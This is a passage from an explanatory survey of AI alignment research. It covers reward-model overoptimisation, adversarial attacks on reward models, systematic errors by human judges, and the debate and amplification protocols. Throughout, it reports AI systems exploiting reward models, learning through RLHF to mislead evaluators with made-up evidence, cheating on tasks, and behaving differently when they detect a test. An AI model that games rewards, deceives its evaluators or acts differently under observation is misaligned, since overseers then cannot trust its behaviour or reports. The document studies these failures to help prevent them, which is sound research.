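The formula fitted the experiments well, even though its derivation assumes that labels provide no information about answers that nobody compared, which is far too pessimistic for real text. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score it reached. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, including when random noise had changed a third of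 the labels. For the smallest proxy, the data were consistent with either this curve or one based on $\log M$, but clearly inconsistent with growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. More labels therefore give developers more room for optimisation, but each further improvement requires many more labels than the last.

### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the system moves away from its original behaviour. Training then maximises

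$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where a higher $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The best possible system under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the earlier example, one original answer in 10,000 exploited an error to get a score of 10. With $\lambda=1$, such answers make up 57% of the new system's output. With $\lambda=2$, they make up only 1.3%, but the average true quality is about 0.4, and no other value of $\lambda$ does noticeably better. Choosing the best of 400 answers does better in this example, with an average true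 quality of 2.7, because it depends only on the ranking of the scores, whereas the penalised objective also depends on their size.

The problem is worse if errors have a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the original system gives an answer with a score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and that nearly all such scores are errors, so these answers are no better than average. A new system could give one of them with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise behave exactly like the original. Its average score would rise by about $\varepsilon t$, while its divergence would be at most $2\varepsilon\log t$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt t$ gives

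$$\text{gain in score}\approx\sqrt t, \qquad \mathrm{KL}\le\frac{2\log t}{\sqrt t}$$

With $t$ at a million, the average score rises by about 1,000 and the divergence is below 0.03. As $t$ grows, the gain grows without limit and the penalty shrinks towards zero, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Training can therefore raise the score and keep the divergence small without improving the answers. In this example, 999 answers in 1,000 still come from the original system, so the average quality hardly changes. But the remaining answer could do serious harm if it were a catastrophic action, even though the divergence is small.

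An AI system can't raise its score without limit when scores follow a bell curve, because extreme scores are then so rare that the penalty for diverging far enough to produce them outweighs the gain. Capping the score also prevents unlimited gains. The reward model can still be wrong below the cap, though, and a low cap keeps it from telling good answers from excellent ones.

### Which schemes reward exploitation?

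*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends the argument beyond reward models. Most proposals for making a powerful AI system safe use a second "helper" system to train or check it. The essay gives subjective ratings of how able the main system would be to exploit the helper, and how strongly the scheme would encourage it to do so:

| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
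|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate or recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Learning to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification based on imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest when the helper provides the training signal, which is why the essay groups debate with ordinary reward models. Debate may protect a human judge from a trick, but it can't if the input fools both the judge and the helper.

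A system that imitates people has much less to gain from exploiting a helper, since it only has to match examples of human behaviour. Its worst fault is likely to be copying the examples too closely. But imitation only reaches about human ability. Amplification tries to go further by having a model delegate parts of a question to copies of itself. The model has little incentive to exploit its copies, because it benefits from avoiding questions that would confuse them. However, it is very capable of exploiting them because it shares their weaknesses, and one bad answer could spread through the whole tree of questions.

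An auditing tool that developers use only for a final check gives the system no training signal. But if they change the training and try again each time a model fails, they create some selection pressure for models that pass. After enough attempts, they may get a model that passes for the wrong reason, just as researchers can overfit to a test set.

The essay's ratings are opinions, but the distinction between ability and incentive is useful. It shows that a developer can lower the risk by no longer rewarding the main system for the helper's approval, even if the helper doesn't improve.

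### Do fresh labels solve the problem?

One commenter on the essay objected that a reward model never has to withstand unlimited optimisation. Developers can train the system for a while, ask people to label its latest answers, update the reward model, then repeat. If the system has found an error in the reward model, the error shows up in those answers and people correct it. The reward model then only has to be accurate for the kinds of answers the current system gives. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more labels. The commenter expected this need to shrink as models improved, as it had so far, and thought companies would have strong commercial reasons to reduce it further. The commenter also thought an exploited reward model would merely make the product less useful.

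Gao and colleagues give a formula that helps to assess this argument. Suppose developers refresh the reward model $k$ times and each round covers a distance $d/k$. If distances add up and every new reward model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the total gold score is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Refreshing therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the score. If each round covers a short fixed distance, the score rises in proportion to the number of rounds and never falls. Under these assumptions, the commenter is right. KataGo's repairs partly support this, because they worked against each current attacker, but not against new ones.

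Adam Gleave of FAR.AI accepted much of this for tasks that people can judge. He thought that at worst the system would move from one error to the next without learning anything useful, which would probably not be dangerous. But he expected the number of labels required to be a serious obstacle. That number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task if people have to correct most errors one by one, but only linearly if the reward model learns the right general lesson. He also pointed out that models had remained vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, and saw no reason why the accidental adversarial training in this process should work better.

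Gleave also doubted that past success would continue. Training on human feedback may need few labels today because it mostly brings out abilities that a model already has. Teaching a model to do something better than any person would take much longer, and the model might exploit the reward model before people could provide enough new labels. He worried that if this rewarded harmful behaviour even briefly, later corrections might teach the system to hide the behaviour rather than stop it. The commenter thought that short periods of bad reward would have little lasting effect, but neither had an experiment to settle the question.

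Gleave suggested a way to avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour at all. Developers would train the system against the current reward model, ask people to label the results, then restore the system to its state before that training and retrain it with the corrected reward model. They could repeat this until people approved of the outcome. Each repetition requires extra training and labels, and Gleave noted that the slowdown would be a useful measure of how much of a burden poor robustness is.

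Fresh labels help much less when people can't recognise a bad answer, because the reward model's errors then remain in the data and every round of training can make them more common. Scalable oversight is meant for this situation. Gleave thought the best reply was that people could answer "I don't know", and that a model might learn to do the same whenever it met an unfamiliar or misleading input. A debate or another oversight method would then settle those cases. Learning when to say "I don't know" should be easier than getting every verdict right, but the model must still recognise inputs designed to fool it.

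The commenter also suggested training without a reward model, for instance by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the system to fit people's comparisons. Gleave guessed that this would hide the problem without removing it, and proposed testing this in the way Gao and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports his guess. It measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained system's answers to existing ones, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods without a separate reward model, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

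### Making the reward model harder to exploit

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. If each of three models overrates a bad answer one time in 10,000 and their errors are independent, all three overrate it only one time in a trillion. But models that learn from the same labels often make the same mistakes. If a tenth of the errors are shared by all three, the rate falls only to about one in 100,000. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation, as measured against a gold model, but systems still exploited misleading features that every model in the group rewarded.

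Adversarial training targets a classifier's errors directly. In a 2025 method by Bukharin and colleagues, one model learns to write poor and unusual answers that a reward model scores highly, and developers then train the reward model on those answers. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) combined four other kinds of adversarial training. They tested the result on 100 prompts for which every reward model initially ranked a good answer above three bad ones. An automatic attack then edited each bad answer, trying up to about 131,000 versions to make it outscore the good one. In a separate test, they inserted an irrelevant sentence into the good answer and checked whether its score rose.

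| Attack | Success before adversarial training | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word-pieces chosen using the reward model's internal workings | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible words suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Insertion of an irrelevant sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The third attack still succeeded almost every time, but it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed, at 62.9% compared with 63.3% before. Adversarial training on one type of attack often gave little protection against the others, much as KataGo's repairs failed to cover new variants of the ring attack. Studies published in 2026 still find reward models that give high scores to nonsense.

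Tamber and colleagues then used the reward models to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, and another AI model judged the resulting answers. With the weaker of two penalties for drifting from the original model's behaviour, the judge preferred the system trained on the more robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the system trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with the rest tied. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The system trained on the robust reward model also drifted less. The improvement is small, and an AI judge may overlook some of the same faults as a reward model.

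Ono and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how training uses its scores. During training, an answer becomes more likely if its score is above the average for its group, and less likely if it is below. An error does the most damage when it lifts a bad answer above the average. Their method therefore estimates how easily a small change to the reward model would move each answer across the average.

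The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights and adds up the results. Let $A_j$ be the amount by which answer $j$ scores above or below the group's average, $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that can bring the answer to the line is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

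Training then multiplies the answer's influence by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change developers want to guard against. Suppose an answer scores 0.5 above average and its features are 5 units from the group's average, so $\Delta_j$ is 0.5/5 = 0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the answer keeps half its influence. An answer with the same features that scores only 0.1 above average gets a multiplier of −1.5, so training makes it less likely despite its above-average score.

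The calculation needs neither extra reward models nor the original labels. In tests on summarising posts and following instructions, Ono and colleagues' method had a higher win rate in most settings than ordinary training, groups of reward models and two other remedies, as measured with a gold model. But the method considers only changes to the reward model's last step, and it works best on errors where the score is close to the average. If the reward model greatly overrates a bad answer, $\Delta_j$ can be large, and training then reinforces that answer almost as strongly as before.

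## Would a classifier that always agreed with human judges be enough?

Developers use adversarial training, fresh labels and more robust reward models to bring a classifier's verdicts closer to people's. Even a classifier that always agreed with careful human judges would approve any bad action that those judges mistook for a good one. People can also label only the behaviour they see, and some situations are too dangerous or too rare to set up.

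### Errors that more labels don't remove

As before, $f(x)$ is the classifier's verdict on action $x$ and $h(x)$ is the human judges' verdict. Let $t(x)$ be the correct verdict. A classifier that always agreed with the judges would have $f(x)=h(x)$ for every action, so it would fail exactly where the judges are wrong, which is where $h(x)\neq t(x)$.

Asking more people removes only some of these failures. If each of 101 judges independently has a 60% chance of being right about an action, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the action is misleading and each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong just as often. A larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely when the judges' error is systematic, meaning that it leans in the same direction each time.

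*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in labels. It leaves open how to reduce these errors, including whether labels improve if judges discuss a case before they vote or get more time. Neither change is certain to help, because discussion can spread a mistake and more time for each label means fewer labels.

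### Do human values have adversarial examples?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that people probably have the same weakness as trained classifiers. Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He had previously assumed that people had something like software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare cases, but he came to think that people might behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly all around it.

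On this view, even an AI system that sincerely tries to help could do harm. While working out what people most want, it would in effect be searching for options that their judgement overrates. It might find a far more addictive video game, or an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument. It could also give people so much power so quickly that their moral ideas no longer applied.

Dai was also worried about AI systems that deliberately manipulate people. Such a system can measure its success by checking whether its target has accepted the values it promotes. A system meant to protect people has no comparable test, because it's unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information.

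One researcher replied that people should be able to notice many adversarial examples, because they can reason explicitly and often know when a question is beyond them. They expected quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning might reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly discussion. But he thought that intuition and reasoning could fail in the same direction, as they seem to in cults and conspiracy theories, and that reasoning probably wouldn't protect people against a much stronger search for mistakes.

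Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong, since they are the standard for judging an AI system's behaviour. Dai had no formal answer, but he suggested that a value someone learned in childhood, or can justify philosophically, is less arbitrary than a reaction to a situation so alien that the person can't picture it properly. A third commenter argued that if people can never identify these mistakes, nobody can fix them, and that if people can identify them, their complete values were never mistaken.

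The dilemma leaves out timing. People often recognise a mistake only after they have had more time, heard from someone else or seen the consequences, and by then they may already have labelled the example. A classifier trained to copy their first judgement would repeat the mistake.

Few of Dai's critics denied that some inputs make people behave badly. One, who worked on a leading approach to alignment, accepted this but disagreed mildly with Dai about how urgent the problem was and thought the possible remedies were quite different from those for machine-learning systems. The main uncertainty is how common such inputs are and how easily an AI system could find them.

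### Images that fool networks

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman et al., 2023) tested whether the small image changes that fool networks also affect people. In one experiment, 389 participants saw pairs of images made from the same photograph, with no time limit. Both might show an omelette, but one had tiny changes that pushed networks towards "cat" and the other had changes that pushed them towards "truck". Participants had to choose which picture looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

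With the smallest changes, at most 2 levels on a 256-level scale, people made the choice the changes favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to design the changes made that choice 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more. But when participants had to say what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with changes eight times as large as the smallest.

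*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had earlier found that people agreed only weakly with networks on other fooling images. Agreement fell nearly to chance when the researchers controlled for superficial clues, such as colour, and for the choice of answers. The later experiment avoids part of this problem, because people changed their choice between the same two pictures when the question changed. Together, the results suggest that people weakly share some of the networks' sensitivities.

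These images don't show how vulnerable people would be to an attack designed for humans. An AI system trained on human approval gets direct feedback about what convinces people, which the designers of the images didn't use.

### Learning to convince evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for human approval. The experiment used two tasks for which the researchers already knew the correct answers.

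In the first task, a language model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In separate runs, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of such arguments and another trained on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. In the second task, a model of the same size wrote programs. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

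The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
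|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The last column includes only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't affect the comparison. A classifier that copied these evaluators perfectly would have accepted about half to two-thirds of the trained models' wrong outputs.

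The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the model gave more of them, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

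Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found what they considered major bugs, which raise serious doubts about how realistic this training was. In the question task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could not check whether an argument was true. The model under training received only the beginning of the passage, which in 86–89% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Training therefore rewarded the model much more for sounding right than for trying to be right.

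The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, and the language model no longer earned higher rewards while becoming less accurate. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance, but rewards and accuracy still didn't move in opposite directions, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text. The critics also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models.

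The original researchers replied that they left the passage out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long article either. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to model a judge who can't verify an answer, but a company training a product would normally give the reward model the relevant text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the facts can make a model more misleading, but weak evidence that ordinary feedback training does so when the facts are available.

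### Research that reviewers can't check

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the same concern to a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. Agents and people would together estimate the probability that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. They assume the agents are not trying to sabotage the work, but argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong.

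Training on approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 results, and reviewers would catch 90 of them. If training eliminates those 90, the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, but reviewers catch none of the 10 that remain. If results containing mistakes like those 10 also look more impressive, training will make such mistakes more common.

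Reviewers are also mainly experienced with human mistakes. An agent might reveal an experiment's purpose to the model under test by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Some AI-written arguments may eventually rely on concepts that no person understands.

Agents also tend to repeat one another's errors, because they share weights, training data and reward models. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each of ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against hidden goals rise to $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of hidden goals falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of hidden goals is still about 33%. Anyone who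 treated the papers as independent would then be far too confident that the model is safe, even if every paper reported its own result correctly.

This argument depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. Many fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even though it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people get systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

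In many fields, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. This correction works well when researchers can test their ideas easily, but less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder. In alignment, people might discover an error only after developers had released a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety assessment.

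Alignment researchers can still learn from mistakes on weaker models, which can do less damage. So the argument is strongest for the step to a system whose first serious failure can't be undone. Whether a method that worked on weaker models will work on that system is again a fuzzy question.

Training agents on related tasks that people can check could reduce the reliance on human approval. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design good new ones. But someone would still have to judge the new tests to know whether this had worked. Debate and similar methods try to make judging easier, but judges still make mistakes, and whether these methods work depends on how well they tolerate those mistakes.

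### Situations that nobody can stage

Even a judge who never made a mistake could label only what a system had done. Redwood's story generator wrote a sentence in response to a prompt, so people could see exactly the behaviour they wanted to control. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander explains why that is harder with an AI system that acts in the world. He compares it to a journalist asking a general who is running for president whether he will become a dictator. The general says that he loves democracy, wins the election and seizes power. His answer revealed little about what he would do in office.

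To find out whether an AI system would behave responsibly in charge of a nuclear arsenal, developers would have to put it in charge of one. Training would require thousands of slightly different versions of the situation, which would be impractical even if it were safe. Developers could have someone dressed as an Air Force colonel give the system fake codes, but a sufficiently intelligent system would see through this, and even if the trick worked, it would probably work only once.

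If a classifier that always agreed with human judges checked every real command before it took effect, developers wouldn't need to stage the situation for the system. But the judges would have to understand what each command did. Developers who used the classifier as a training signal would still need examples of how the system behaved when it believed the situation was real.

Alexander reports that the field's plan in 2022 was to make the system believe it controlled the nuclear arsenal by finding the internal activity that represents this belief and switching it on. The system might then take actions that people couldn't interpret, so researchers would also need to learn its plan without relying on what it tells them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hoped that its work on "eliciting latent knowledge", or extracting what a model knows directly from its internal workings, would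 one day make this possible.

### Making a model believe it

In the closest experiments, researchers try to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add notes called type hints to its code more often in tests than in normal use. They then steered the model, meaning they adjusted its internal activity, so that it behaved in tests as it did in normal use. They derived the adjustment from the model as it was before this training, so they didn't need to know in advance how the training would change its behaviour. But the behaviour was harmless, and they had planted it themselves. Hiding the signs of a test is also a much more modest goal than convincing a model that it commands nuclear weapons.

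Realistic tests are another option. When AISI re-ran real tasks in a test environment, models couldn't reliably tell the re-runs from the originals, but they could recognise invented safety scenarios to some extent.

A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it believes about the test than on whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

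Newer models may behave more like Alexander's general. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, with a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

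### Learning its true reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, which sometimes reveals a motive that their behaviour doesn't. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model decides how to answer by working out what will earn the best grade. People who saw only the answer might label it good, even though the model's reason for giving it might not apply outside training. But a model may still have such a motive when its written reasoning doesn't mention one. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for example, what models write gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test.

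Researchers therefore also examine models' internal activity. According to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used this evidence to look for cases where Claude Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The method can detect one kind of reason for a model's choices, but it is far from giving a full and reliable account of the model's plan.

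A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, may also fail on the mistakes people find hardest to see. An earlier version of the probe used by Wen and colleagues had detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them when given a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tried their probe on the model trained to pass simple tests, it did little better than guessing, possibly because this model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. If so, even a perfect method for reading its internal activity would not have exposed the errors.

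## Can debate and amplification work with judges that make mistakes?

Amplification and debate both break a hard question into parts that people can judge. People will still misjudge some parts, and a model trained to copy their judgements will probably misjudge more. If one misjudged part can decide the answer to the whole question, a strong searcher only has to find one such part.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

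In 2018, Yudkowsky described where he thought he disagreed with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI who had proposed amplification. Christiano hoped to train a system on human judgements, use it to help train a more capable one, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent, which usually trains neural networks through many small adjustments, to leave "weird squiggles" in what the network learned. These are the errors that adversarial examples expose, and he thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also expected a powerful system to run into them without an attacker, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one.

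Yudkowsky didn't think repeating the process would help, because a system with squiggles would pass them on when it trained its successor. He also argued that the first system would already have to be dangerous. In his view, a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned mind with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years, so a system able to align its successors must be very capable, and only gradient descent would have shaped it.

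Christiano replied that the method didn't have to work on the first try, since researchers could experiment on weaker systems whose failures do little harm. He compared the goal to a cryptographic library. Writing one takes a lot of work, and the first attempts to scale it up reveal mistakes. Once it is right, users can respond to faster computers by choosing a longer key, without anyone redesigning the library. He wanted alignment to work the same way, so that it would keep taking little effort compared with making AI more capable.

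Christiano put the chance that alignment scales this well at more than 1/3, and described Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that it doesn't. This is a large disagreement, but Christiano's figure doesn't mean he expects success. He also gave significant probability to a future in which alignment needs continual ad hoc repairs.

The attacks on image classifiers and KataGo support Yudkowsky's prediction about individual trained models. They don't show whether a procedure that combines many unreliable judgements can be more reliable than any one of them, as Christiano's plan requires.

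### Amplification

Amplification starts with a model that answers easy questions about as well as a person. To answer a harder question, a person or a model splits it into sub-questions, gives each one to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer in a single step. The new model replaces the old one, and the process repeats. If each split produces ten sub-questions, three rounds produce a model that imitates a tree with 1,000 questions at the bottom.

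Splitting a task makes random mistakes worse unless something corrects them. If each of 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of being wrong and a single wrong answer ruins the result, the result is almost always wrong. Christiano's first remedy, reliability amplification, is to ask several copies of the model and combine their answers. If errors are independent, a majority vote among five copies cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.001%, and all 1,000 answers are then right about 99% of the time. Each round of training can introduce new errors, so voting has to remove errors faster than training adds them.

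Voting fails when every copy makes the same mistake. Christiano therefore also proposed security amplification, which aims to make inputs that fool the overseer harder to find. Each copy sees only a small piece of the problem, so an attacker has few ways to fool it. A long essay might manipulate a reader, but a copy that answers a narrow question about five words of it is much harder to manipulate. If a sub-question can take only 65,536 forms (16 bits), people could check every one.

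If each round doubled the difficulty of finding a bad input, ten rounds would multiply it by about 1,000. This would be like choosing a longer key in Christiano's cryptographic library. But an attack on the overall question might still work after the question is split into parts. The closest practical test is discouraging, because attackers still beat KataGo even though its search combines many calls to one network.

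Splitting a question into small pieces also makes the original question harder to express. Yudkowsky doubted that written steps capture everything that makes people intelligent. Someone who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks an important ability, and inspecting their sentences one by one wouldn't supply it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

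Some sub-questions may be almost as hard as the original. Experts may disagree, for instance, about how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole safety assessment. Splitting the question still helps if people judge each part more accurately than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

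### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which one wins. The debaters narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One debater writes the code, and the other says that one function returns the wrong value for some input. The first debater traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a software library. They then disagree about which version of the library the company uses, and the judge can look that up without having to understand the program.

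All the arguments the debaters could have made form a tree, with human judgements at its leaves. Suppose a claim is true only if both of its sub-claims are true. A debater who says the claim is false must point to a false sub-claim. If that sub-claim is true whenever either of two smaller claims is true, the opponent must point to a true one. They take turns until they reach a leaf. A tree with 20 levels like these has about a million leaves, but the judge checks only one. The debater who is right about the original claim always has a winning move.

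The debaters can also use cross-examination, in which one of them (Alice) writes out a whole computation and the other (Bob) points to a step he says is wrong. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show, if the computation has $s$ steps, each combining two earlier values, the judge has to read only

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For about a million steps, this is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the step Bob chose, and the other three are its output and two inputs.

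With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. One example is who wins from a given position in the board game Hex. A single adviser who gives the same judge a written argument can convince the judge only of answers that have short, checkable proofs.

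This result applies to ideal players. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which argues for the truth. Debate won't work if lying is easier than refuting a lie.

The result also assumes that the judge is right about the leaf. Suppose Alice presents a correct argument with a million essential steps, and the judge is wrong about one step in 1,000. The judge would then reject about 1,000 correct steps, and Bob can win by pointing to any of them. Alice can also win with a false argument. If she can choose among 10,000 false arguments with one flaw each, the judge will overlook the flaw in about ten of them, and she can present one of those. The debaters can therefore find the judge's errors as effectively as they find each other's.

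Asking a judge the same question repeatedly can correct for random errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a 2024 protocol for a judge who may answer the same question differently each time. Alice states the probability of a "yes" at each step, and Bob can dispute one of her figures. The judge then answers the question at that step many times, and the average is compared with Alice's figure.

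The number of repetitions needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is. If shifting every probability by one percentage point shifts the final probability by at most one point, the published formula requires about 20 million repetitions. The proof is conservative, so fewer may be enough in practice, perhaps with a model replacing the judge. But repetition does not remove systematic errors.

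### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had emerged in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts so that both sides know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that $x$ is prime. Both debaters can quickly tell that she is wrong by running a standard test. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has to choose a range that does, but to find one he would have to factor $x$, which no known method for ordinary computers can do in a reasonable time. If the chosen part is divided into ten again at each step, for six levels in total, and Bob chooses at random, he finds a single flaw in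 only one debate in a million on average.

Prover–estimator debate, introduced in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks a claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate for it was too high, too low or about right. If she gets the direction right, her reward depends on the size of his error. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

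If one of ten parts is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his error is only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error falls to about one point, so she gains very little by hiding it.

An honest Alice must still be able to win. Otherwise Bob could defeat a good argument by slightly lowering his estimates for many of its parts. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. If no part's verdict changes with probability greater than $\delta$, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

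$$\Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\delta$$

A lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and about two-thirds do. To overturn it, you have to change the verdict on about a quarter of the supporting papers. If you choose that quarter at random, each supporting paper has about a 25% chance of changing, but the conclusion always changes, so $\rho$ is about 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 10, because changing one randomly chosen step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

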